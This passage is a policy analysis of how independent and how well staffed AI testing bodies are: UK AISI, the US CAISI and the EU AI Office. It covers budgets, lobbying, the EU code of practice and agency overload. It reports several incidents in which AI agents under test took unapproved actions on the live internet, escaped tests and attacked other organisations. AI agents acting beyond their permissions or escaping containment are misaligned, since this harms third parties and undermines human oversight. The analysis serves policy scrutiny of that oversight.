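The episode adds the danger that a company will withhold a model from a tester it likes because the company's own government has asked it to. This has little to do with how candid the institute is. British law could reduce the danger by making testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but that would not help with a model such as Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only in the United States.

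### From "safety" to "security"

Ministers have also changed what the institute studies. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced its new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. It kept its work on cyber-attacks and on chemical and biological weapons. It gained a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office, to study crimes such as fraud and the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. It would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

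Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", although the same announcement said it would not focus on certain subjects, including bias. Both statements could be roughly true if bias had been a small part of its programme. The institute has kept some research on wider social harms, including a large study, published in *Science*, of how AI models persuade people. Rost therefore overstates the exclusions when he writes that the government excluded broader societal harms as well as bias and discrimination.

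He is right that the change narrowed whose concerns the institute represents. Someone refused a loan by a biased system has less reason to look to a security institute for help. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, an American research group that often criticises large technology companies, interprets the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. It warns that such systems carry security risks of their own. If AI Now is right, UK AISI could end up judging models that its partners in government want to use.

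On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to find ways for AI to help the economy grow. Ministers are therefore presenting the company as an economic partner while their own staff at the institute test its models for dangers. This doesn't show that Anthropic influenced the new mission.

Choosing which subjects the institute studies is a lawful policy decision, and Kyle announced this one openly. Nobody has shown that he altered a finding or that the institute was about to publish an awkward report on bias, so the evidence for political interference is weak. The renaming is better evidence that the institute's scope has little protection. A minister who later found its cyber tests inconvenient could drop them in the same way.

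### The institute's own testing incident

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that UK AISI was testing took actions on the live internet that its staff had not approved. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes what appears to be the same test, involving Anthropic's Mythos, and reports that researchers stopped it after about an hour.

In *Artificial intelligence update*, the minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament on 7 September about the incident and those at OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute had stopped all relevant activity, investigated and published the results, so the public already knew of the incident from the institute itself. This was a creditable response from an organisation that depends on its reputation for competence.

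The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, and he admitted in his statement that existing good practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented all the summer's incidents. The National Cyber Security Centre, one of UK AISI's closest partners, already advised on such practice. UK AISI is now restricting internet access more tightly, monitoring tests in real time and isolating models better, which suggests that its earlier precautions were too weak.

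The institute also investigated itself, the kind of conflict Congress wanted to avoid when it made the US National Transportation Safety Board independent. The Budget of October 2026 included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. The unit could provide an outside check if ministers let it examine government laboratories as well as companies.

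The damage to the institute's standing seems to have been small. Eastern Eye's August article presents the summer's discoveries mainly as an answer to people who doubted that Britain needed such a body. OpenAI's Astra still went through the institute's tests before its release in September. In October ministers promised more money, which is not how politicians respond to a public failure in Carpenter and Lewis's model.

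There are two likely reasons. The incident demonstrated the kind of danger the institute was set up to study, and OpenAI and Anthropic had had similar failures, so UK AISI looked no more careless than the industry. Neither would be as good an excuse for a second incident. Companies can also reasonably ask how safely an outside tester will handle a model with its safeguards switched off. No public evidence connects the incident with the American request to withhold models, and officials gave a different reason for that request.

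### Testers who advise ministers

Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) reports that she gave up both full-time posts because of personal circumstances. She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

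The arrangement helped the prime minister, who could ask someone who understood the tests what they meant. But Narayan's tribute to Leung also credited her with securing an AI deal with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones, which are areas where the government encourages companies to build data centres. She therefore helped lead the search for dangers in AI models while also helping to attract investment in AI. A serious finding about a company considering a British data centre would have put those two jobs in conflict. There is no public evidence that she softened such a finding, but the institute had no formal separation between the two jobs to reassure a sceptic.

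Her departure will show whether the institute's influence depended on her. If the prime minister's next adviser comes from elsewhere and has little contact with the testers, their work could have less influence, even if nobody intends that.

The best evidence of the institute's influence came in November. Its directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that risks were growing, that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", and that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. On 30 November Burnham read the letter's main conclusion to a committee of MPs, including the directors' caveat that they remained "highly uncertain", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

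A British prime minister heard a technical warning, repeated it fairly accurately and let the public read the original. This compares well with the US, where CAISI's assessments of Mythos and Fable appear to have had little effect on the president's decision.

However, the warning also suited Burnham, because the government had already decided to make AI a central subject of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also records that Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter. A politician therefore had a say over publication in London as well as in Washington, although Burnham used it to release a document. A letter criticising one of his own policies, such as a deal with a company whose models had failed an evaluation, would be a much harder test of the institute's freedom.

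On balance, closeness to ministers has helped UK AISI more than it has visibly harmed it. The known benefits include a warning that reached Parliament. The suspected harms have not been confirmed, but this could change quickly under a prime minister who wanted reassurance from the institute.

### The extra £120 million

Four days before the Budget of 28 October 2026, the government promised the institute another £120 million. The money was part of a package that HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presented as a way to spread AI's benefits, support British companies and protect the country. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirms that the chancellor, John Healey, included the £120 million in the Budget.

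The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* does not specify the period the £120 million covers. Over two years, it would nearly double the institute's budget of about £66 million a year. Over four years, it would add a little less than half. Either would be a large increase, but only a published yearly budget would show how much the institute can safely spend on permanent staff.

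Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* describes the money as support for testing and research, and neither report mentions a new legal duty with it. But ministers have been adding to the institute's work in other ways. They have asked it to help draw up international technical standards, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies. The institute is also working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, although the new £40 million unit may take over much of that job.

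Under the same package, OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models in a separate biosecurity programme. This gives ministers another reason to avoid a quarrel with two companies whose models UK AISI tests. None of the credits are reported to go to the institute, so they don't make it financially dependent on the companies.

### Design or goodwill

UK AISI's position rests mostly on goodwill, and some of that goodwill is foreign.

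| Advantage | Who could end it | How |
|---|---|---|
| A large budget | The Treasury and ministers | A later spending decision |
| Early access to models | Companies, or American officials through them | Refusing or delaying a model |
| The prime minister's attention | The prime minister | Choosing other advisers |
| Regular publication | Ministers | An instruction to stop |
| Inspect, its open-source testing software | Nobody can recall copies already released | – |

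The goodwill has lasted through an election and a change of leader, which is a better record than CAISI's. It is also based on national interest, since the institute gives Britain influence over a technology it mostly buys from abroad, and any government would be reluctant to give that up. But the same interest could lead ministers to accept gentler testing if an American president made it a condition of access or investment.

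Ministers have shown little urgency about replacing voluntary cooperation with law. Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to legislate wherever necessary. IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in the measures announced that day. A parliamentary committee has called for a separate regulator. Taylor (2026) writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute is in a delicate position while such calls grow louder, because it also keeps Britain in touch with the countries developing the most powerful agents.

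A minister could silence UK AISI without a new law. The main obstacle would be that many people would notice. Companies use its findings to fix their models, security experts cite its reports, and a prime minister has quoted its judgement to Parliament. Carpenter's work on reputation suggests that audiences like these would make an order to stop publishing more politically damaging, but they could not prevent one.

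## Do legal powers protect the EU AI Office?

A company can end UK AISI's access to its models, but it can't lawfully refuse the EU AI Office access to a model it sells in Europe. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents and access to models from developers, and the European Commission can fine those that refuse. A company that wants lenient treatment now has more reason to try to influence the rules the Office enforces and the politicians who decide how strictly to enforce them.

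### A regulator inside the Commission

The Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces many of them, set up the Office by its own decision of 24 January 2024, according to the OECD. The Office belongs to the Commission's department for digital policy and answers to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technological sovereignty. It has no separate board, and its powers legally belong to the Commission as a whole.

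The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, so a German minister can't lawfully give the Office orders. Commissioner Virkkunen can, and the Commission could also break up the Office's safety unit without amending the AI Act. Lewis's finding that a statute protects American agencies is only partly reassuring here, because the Act protects the powers better than it protects the staff who use them.

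The Office has to promote AI as well as regulate it. Of the six units that the European Commission lists, one handles AI safety and another handles "Excellence in AI and Robotics". TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes Virkkunen as calling faster development of Europe's own models the most important task. A serious finding against Mistral, the French developer, would bring these two jobs into conflict.

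### What the Office can demand

The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Developers of the most capable ones must also test them, reduce any "systemic risks" of large-scale harm, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. If the Office doubts that a developer is complying, it can take these steps:

1. Request information. The request must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.
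2. Evaluate the model. The Office can do this if the company's answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code.
3. Require changes. The Commission can order new safeguards and, in serious cases, restrict the model or take it off the European market.
4. Impose a fine. The maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

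The percentage is the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

The AI Office's legal powers have gaps. A legal briefing, Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, describes a power to inspect premises and interview people that applies only in cases about certain AI systems, which are products built on AI models. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply with the Act.

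### Who wrote the code of practice

The Act requires developers to assess systemic risks but does not specify which risks to test for or how. A voluntary code of practice supplies much of that detail, and companies can show that they comply with the law by following it. A company that got one sentence of the code weakened could benefit in every later evaluation.

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to chair the drafting of the code, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society began work in September 2024. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, and collected comments on each. They published the final code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late.

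Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The Commission had announced this at the outset, explaining that the developers were the ones who would have to follow the code. It promised to share minutes with the other participants.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and the German group LobbyControl criticised these workshops in their report *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025). They alleged that the workshops gave large technology companies a structural advantage over civil society, and that the companies used it to weaken the code.

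One change between drafts fits that allegation. The first two drafts required developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft moved it to a list of additional risks for them to consider, leaving four compulsory: cyber-attacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested.

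The Commission presented the third draft as more streamlined and reflecting participants' feedback. The chairs also had a legal argument for the change, because the Act defines systemic risks as specific to the most capable models, and much simpler systems can discriminate too. The final code partly reversed the change by telling companies to consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks.

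Companies clearly had privileged access, but how much they changed the text is uncertain. Many safety researchers would have chosen the same four risks without any commercial motive. The companies also didn't get everything they wanted. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta refused to sign the code and that X signed only the chapter on safety and security. Comparing the workshop minutes with successive drafts would show whether particular sentences changed after particular companies objected.

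### Threats from Washington, requests from European capitals

Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that the US government had also objected to the code, in a letter from its mission to the EU to the Commission. President Trump was threatening to retaliate for fines on American technology companies. Virkkunen had already told the Financial Times that she wanted to "help and support" companies in applying the AI rules, according to *Uniunea Europeana incepe investitia masiva in inteligenta artificiala*.

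In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. The American ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, later said his government would not let anyone regulate American companies so heavily that they could not outpace China, according to Calea Europeană's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*.

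These threats are aimed at the testers' superiors. A scientist in the safety unit no longer needs to worry that the Office will lose its access because of an honest report. But the Commission also runs Europe's trade policy, so commissioners considering a fine on OpenAI have to think about how American tariffs would affect European carmakers. There is no public evidence that Washington has stopped a case under the AI Act, and the Google fine shows that the Commission will sometimes accept the risk.

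Some pressure came from inside Europe. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in the AI rules in June 2025. In July, more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay. The Commission refused to pause the Act, but in November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that would delay parts of the Act.

### What the Omnibus changed

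The amendments became law in the summer of 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* gives the new dates for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to choose staff. The Omnibus also removed products already covered by EU machinery law from the Act's scope. Siemens had been one of the main advocates of this change, according to Antena 3's *Scandal la Comisia Europeană*.

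| Subject | Change | Effect on the Office |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI systems | Rules delayed to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems inside regulated products | Small, since national authorities enforce most of these rules |
| Machinery | Removed from the Act's scope | Small |
| AI that generates sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | Banned from 2 December 2026 | More work where the Office supervises the system |
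| Systems built by the same company as the underlying model, or integrated into very large online platforms and search engines | Supervision concentrated in the Office | Many more products to oversee |
| General-purpose models | Enforcement date kept at 2 August 2026 | Powers arrived on time |

The original Act already let the Office supervise a system whose developer had also built the underlying model. The Commission's proposal made that responsibility exclusive and extended the Office's supervision to large platforms, and Mondaq describes both as part of the Office's current role. Industry won delays and an exemption elsewhere in the Act, while the Office gained duties. If its staff does not grow to match, the extra duties could weaken its supervision of frontier models even with its powers over them unchanged.

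The chair of Siemens's supervisory board, Jim Hagemann Snabe, is also the Commission's unpaid special envoy for industrial AI until the end of March 2027. He will write a report on subjects that include advanced AI. Four civil society organisations complained about a conflict of interest, according to the European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026). The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, is examining how the Commission handled the appointment.

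In its defence, the Commission says anyone will be able to read and criticise Snabe's report. But it has refused to give members of the European Parliament some of the documents about his appointment, according to UA.News' *EU Ombudsman investigates appointment of Siemens chair as AI envoy*. There is no sign that Snabe can direct the Office, so the case is evidence about industry's access to the Commission but weak evidence about the testers.

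### A small unit with late appointments

In spring 2026, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most of the unit had technical backgrounds. By late July, the unit had 36 people according to Stan (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or 37 according to a Politico count cited by tportal (*Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*). Departures or different ways of counting could explain the lower figures.

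AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Office was gaining another 38 people as enforcement began, but doesn't say which units they would join. If all of them joined the safety unit, that unit would roughly double in size, but the Office also needs staff for its new responsibility for AI systems.

The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until December 2025, when the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse, a career official with a doctorate in neuroscience. Applications for the Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, but the Commission did not announce its choice, the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate, until the summer of 2026. Both posts were empty throughout the drafting of the code, when the Office most needed senior people to answer the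 companies' technical arguments.

Transformer blamed low pay, slow recruitment, and a rule that staff must be EU citizens. Recent job advertisements offered $55,000 to $120,000, and at least two staff had left for UK AISI. In autumn 2026 the EU opened a competition for 240 AI specialists, but it covers many EU bodies. According to Insider.gr's *494 προσλήψεις διοικητικών υπαλλήλων σε ΑΙ και Κυβερνοασφάλεια*, candidates had until 13 October to apply and then face several rounds of tests. The Office therefore probably won't get many of these specialists before 2027.

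### The first requests

The Office first used its new powers in the last week of August 2026. Virkkunen told reporters that it sent questions about safety to about ten developers of the most advanced models, and questions about copyright and training data to about twenty companies. The safety questions covered security, testing by outside experts, and monitoring after release. The Office also sent guidance on how to carry out an outside evaluation.

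It is not entirely clear how binding these requests were. Mondaq calls them legally binding and says a developer can be fined for ignoring one. But Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that they were titled "Simple request for information", and in other areas of EU law a company may decline to answer a "simple" request. The companies answered, so the Office hasn't had to test whether the requests were binding.

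On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about AI agents that had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Both companies had reported incidents, but Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learnt of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also said the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

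Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Many of the Act's duties begin when a company puts a model on the European market, and a model under test may not be on sale anywhere. Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). If a court disagreed, the Office's powers would be weakest before release, when UK AISI does some of its most useful work by agreement.

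### Less dependent on permission, still dependent on information

By May 2026, three months before its powers took effect, the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without getting access to it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had offered access to a different model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. UK AISI had already tested Mythos by agreement, so a good reputation and skilled staff were more useful for getting access that spring than a statute whose powers had not yet started.

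A developer that lets such talks drag on now risks a fine if its model is on the European market. This does make the Office less dependent on developers, but by early December it had not publicly used its powers to evaluate a model, order a change or impose a fine. Its new channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build products on the models could also help it check what developers report.

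The Office still needs companies to notice and report what happens inside their laboratories, and it needs enough experts to recognise when a company's answers are inadequate. A company can also avoid the Act by keeping a model out of Europe, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. This would sacrifice a lot of revenue for a popular product, but little for a specialised model with a few American customers.

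Legal powers have probably also given companies more reason to lobby, because a company that can no longer refuse a test gains more from changing what the test must cover. The evidence can't show how much lobbying the powers caused, since companies were already lobbying over the Act before it passed. The disputes over the code and the Omnibus do show that companies had good access to the people writing the rules.

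A decision that costs a powerful company money would be better evidence of the Office's independence than any number of information requests. Commission officials say they want a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Those six months end in early February 2027.

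## Can the institutes do the work they have been given?

An institute with too few testers can do little with legal powers or ministers' support. CAISI seems to have too few. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* describes "rapidly expanding demands" on the centre and a plan to publish only four test reports in 2027 if the centre gets no extra money. UK AISI has much more money, but ministers keep adding to its work.

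### What each institute has to do

When the US commerce secretary renamed the centre in June 2025, he gave it six tasks, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*:

- develop guidelines for AI security and help industry write voluntary standards
- make testing agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of risks to national security
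- assess American and foreign AI systems and the state of international competition
- look for security flaws, hidden "backdoors" and foreign influence in adversaries' systems
- coordinate evaluations with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies
- represent American interests abroad, partly by opposing burdensome foreign regulation

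NIST still lists all six under the centre's newest name. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended more, but doesn't legally require them. IFP, a think tank in Washington, interprets the plan to mean that the centre should bring AI experts into government, build tests and standards, monitor new models continuously, and share its findings with industry and other countries. This work would include helping to set up a system for banks and utilities to warn each other about AI-enabled attacks.

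In March 2026, the centre's chief of staff presented five focus areas, including spreading AI through the American economy and protecting American AI from adversaries, according to NIST slides (2026). In May, the centre added pre-release tests through agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, NIST announced. A June executive order put other agencies in charge of classified cyber tests, but CNA reports that the centre still has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment.

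The AI Security Institute's own list of its tasks is shorter: testing models, informing British and allied governments, and researching ways to make AI safer. The research alone covers seven areas, from cyber-attacks to AI's influence on people's opinions. Ministers removed bias and freedom of speech from its work in 2025, and the *Letter AI Security Institute* says that other government programmes would deal with those subjects.

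| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | The six tasks above | Test models, inform governments, research solutions |
| Added later | Action Plan tasks; tests for three more companies; part of the White House's testing framework | Criminal misuse; technical standards; advice to other countries; help with incidents involving AI agents |
| Taken away | Nothing from the published list | Bias and freedom of speech |
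| Yearly budget | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan | £66 million, before the extra £120 million promised in October 2026 |
| Technical staff | No published figure; perhaps 30 to 45 staff of all kinds | More than 100 |
| Other resources | Experts in other federal agencies | Priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion; over £15 million for research grants |

The estimate of CAISI's staff is rough. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many people. If that comparison used a figure of a hundred British employees, CAISI would have about thirty, and it would have more if the British figure included policy and support teams. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and $15 million for 42, with nothing left for computing. NIST's budget lists 93 AI posts, but those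 cover all of its AI work.

### Why the budget figures differ

CAISI's annual funding is correctly reported as either $10 million or about $15 million, depending on whether a loan is counted. Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI in the 2026 fiscal year, including $10 million for CAISI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The centre had also received $10 million in each of the two previous years. It had a separate $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to government technology. IFP spreads the loan over two years, adding $5 million to each.

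The ratios with UK AISI differ for the same reason. At about $1.33 to the pound, £66 million is $88 million. That is 8.8 times $10 million (AP gives the inverse, about one-eighth) and 5.9 times $15 million (Transformer's "almost six times"). AP's comparison is now the better one, because the loan covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026, the second of which ended on 30 September 2026.

Neither ratio measures testing capacity very well. UK AISI passes some money to outside researchers, and it can use public supercomputers on top of its budget. The staff ratio, a little over three to one, is probably closer to the difference in how much testing each can do.

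The administration has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget to $27 million for the 2027 fiscal year. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $28 million, probably because it counts about $1 million for inflation twice. CAISI is the only programme for which NIST proposed an increase, in a budget that would cut NIST's total funding by more than half. A simple wish to cut the centre's funding therefore can't explain how the White House has treated its directors and reports. But the centre had not received the money by November, when AP still put its allocation at $10 million.

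The request would create 34 posts, 29 of them technical, including five for evaluation scientists and two for specialists in cyber-attacks. Because hiring takes time, NIST expects the posts to provide the equivalent of only 25 full-time staff in the first year. With the increase, it plans to publish eight reports in 2027 and twelve a year from 2029. Without it, the number would rise from four to five.

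An agency asking for money has a reason to make its present budget look inadequate, and a count of published reports leaves out tests that stay private. The targets also date from before June, when officials told the centre to stop publishing. The halt was not complete at first: by late July CAISI had published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

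### How much money would be enough?

At the July 2026 hearing, Michael Kratsios spoke of recruiting testers for "tours of duty" and told Representative Jay Obernolte that such recruiting and testing "does require resources". Obernolte, a California Republican, has a bill that would write the centre into law with $20 million a year, but he thought it would really need "closer to $100 million a year". FedScoop reports that he had withdrawn an amendment for that amount in June, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need.

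| Source | Yearly amount | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Regular funding | $10 million | Four or five published reports |
| IFP's "limited" centre | $26 million | Basic tests for the gravest risks and baseline standards, with little work abroad or with industry |
| Administration's request | $27 million | Eight published reports, rising to twelve |
| IFP's "equipped" centre | $84 million | Every Action Plan task related to AI readiness |
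| Obernolte's estimate | About $100 million | No published breakdown |

IFP's larger figure includes $24.6 million to build tests and standards and $13.7 million to run tests and monitor new models. IFP consulted people at leading evaluation organisations and compared its staffing estimates with UK AISI's, so the similarity between its $84 million and UK AISI's $88 million is weak evidence that either figure is right. IFP assumed the same salary for everyone, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior scientists.

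The administration, the bill's sponsor and IFP disagree about the amount, but all three put it at more than two and a half times the centre's regular $10 million budget. That budget has not changed in three years, while the centre's tasks have multiplied. This is good evidence of overload. A list of high-risk models left untested for lack of staff would be stronger evidence, but nobody has published one for either institute. The case that UK AISI is overloaded is weak, because its budget is large, it chooses much of its own work, and it has just received more money.

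### Why work grows faster than budgets

NIST sent Congress its request for the 2027 fiscal year in April 2026. That year runs until September 2027, so officials had to estimate the centre's needs up to eighteen months ahead. IFP points out that officials prepared the request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, two models that are much better at carrying out cyber-attacks. By June, work on the 2028 budget had begun, and NIST's budget office was still waiting for Congress to settle the 2027 one.

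New models arrive much faster than NIST plans to report on them. In spring and summer 2026, CAISI's possible subjects included Mythos, Fable, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 from American companies, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 from Chinese ones. These seven models already outnumber the four reports NIST planned for all of 2027 without an increase.

Each test also takes more work than it used to. To compare a model with experts on a two-week task, testers need several experts to spend two weeks each on it, whereas a one-hour task takes an expert only an hour. A model's score increasingly depends on the software around it, so testers have to try different set-ups. Then, IFP notes, they must read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see whether it solved the problem properly, tried every possible answer, or failed because the question was faulty.

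Incidents create unscheduled work. Obernolte cited the attack on Hugging Face as proof of CAISI's urgency in the same week that OpenAI disclosed its model's role. Incidents can also take time away from testing, as when UK AISI stopped its relevant tests to investigate what its own agents had done on the internet.

Politicians also want answers quickly. After the release of Mythos and GPT-5.5, the White House set up a task force within days, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. Such requests tend to go to the few specialists who already have the most to do. These specialists are hard to replace because hiring new staff may take months.

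### What overloaded agencies drop

Knill, Steinebach and Zink (2025), in *Bureaucratic Overload and Organizational Policy Triage*, study what public bodies do when their duties outgrow their staff. They call the usual response "policy triage", in which an organisation regularly neglects some tasks to carry out others. They judge its severity by how often this happens and how much the organisation gives up, from briefly delaying a duty to abandoning it.

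An agency with too much work may keep the tasks that do the most good, or the simple ones that it can finish quickly. It may deal with its oldest duties first if it worries about the law, but if it worries about politicians, it will favour new duties and whatever is in the news. A testing institute that thought mainly of efficiency would run automated tests and postpone human uplift studies, while one that thought mainly of ministers would examine the model in the headlines before a riskier one that few people had heard of.

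The earlier article *Bureaucratic overload and organizational policy triage* (Zink, Knill and Steinebach, 2024) examined 16 social and environmental agencies in Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy and the UK, using 140 interviews, 41 of them with the agencies' own staff. In these agencies, a growing list of duties led to triage whether or not the budget had also been cut. Officials have a reason to say they are overworked, but the researchers checked their accounts with outsiders. The researchers picked the agencies responsible for the most policies, so the results may exaggerate how common the problem is.

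A new priority can reduce an agency's other work even when no one announces a cut, and inspection records from the United States provide evidence of this that doesn't depend on what officials say. In *Administrative overload and policy triage*, Kaplaner, Knill and Steinebach (2025) studied the introduction of the Acid Rain Program, under which the Environmental Protection Agency limited pollution from power stations. Using a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how two groups change over the same period, they found that inspections fell significantly at industrial sites outside the programme as officials moved their attention to the sites within it.

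*The United Kingdom* (Knill, Steinebach and Zink, 2025) reports that overload has weakened the Environment Agency's monitoring, enforcement and crisis preparation in England. German state ministries typically put off long-term planning and tasks that the law doesn't require. Outsiders may not notice for years that an agency has stopped this work. At a testing institute, the most vulnerable tasks are probably retesting models after release, improving elicitation, replacing test questions that companies may have seen, and rehearsing for emergencies.

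This also explains why overload is seldom visible. *Conclusion* (Knill, Steinebach and Zink, 2025) found no obvious general breakdown in the countries it studied, even though staff at the working level were chronically overburdened. Readers of a report on a tested model learn nothing about the models that testers passed over. NIST's performance measure makes this worse because it counts published reports, and CAISI could reach twelve a year by choosing easy models and testing them lightly.

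Knill and colleagues argue that agencies resort to triage less when politicians can't shift blame for failures onto them, when the agencies can obtain more resources, and when their staff are committed enough to compensate. Politicians have more reason to fund an institute if voters will hold them responsible for its mistakes. Formal autonomy generally makes it easier to blame the institute instead, so making institutes more independent could weaken that reason. UK AISI's place inside a ministry exposes it to interference, but may also have helped it get money.

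People who believe in their work will do unpaid hours, which can hide overload for a while, but they may eventually leave. AP reports departures from CAISI but doesn't say whether workload was a reason.

### A worked example

The figures here are invented and don't describe either institute. Suppose companies release 25 frontier models a year and a full evaluation of each takes 60 person-weeks. Evaluating them all would take 25 × 60 = 1,500 person-weeks. An institute with 30 testers, each working 44 weeks a year after holidays and training, has 30 × 44 = 1,320. It is short by 180 person-weeks, or three evaluations.

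In general, the number of evaluations left undone is

*N − (T·w − u)/c*

where *N* is the number of releases, *T* the number of testers, *w* the weeks each works, *u* the person-weeks spent on urgent requests and *c* the cost of one evaluation.

| Situation | Full evaluations left undone | Person-weeks each if the institute tests every model | Testers needed to avoid a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
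| No urgent requests | 3 | 53 | 35 |
| One urgent request of 200 person-weeks | About 6 | 45 | 39 |
| The same request, and longer tasks raise the cost to 72 person-weeks | About 9 | 45 | 46 |

A single urgent request doubles the number of missed evaluations. If the institute spreads its time evenly instead of skipping evaluations, it can still publish 25 reports, each based on about three-quarters of the work it needed. Readers would notice six missing reports more easily than 25 thin ones, so a director who wants to avoid criticism has a reason to publish the thin ones.

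The yearly totals understate the problem. The institute can do 330 person-weeks of work in a quarter, enough for five and a half evaluations. If companies release ten models in one quarter and five in each of the others, the institute will miss or delay more than four evaluations in the busy quarter. It could catch up on one or two later, but by then the public would already be using the models.

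### Remedies and their costs

An institute could publish its criteria for choosing models, then list each year the models that met them but went untested. UK AISI has described its criteria in general terms, but outsiders can't check how it applies them. A published list would not give the institute more testers, but it would let outsiders see which models it had passed over and make it harder for a minister to have a foreign rival's model tested first. Publishing the criteria would also show companies how to stay just below a threshold, so the institute should keep the right to test any model that worries it.

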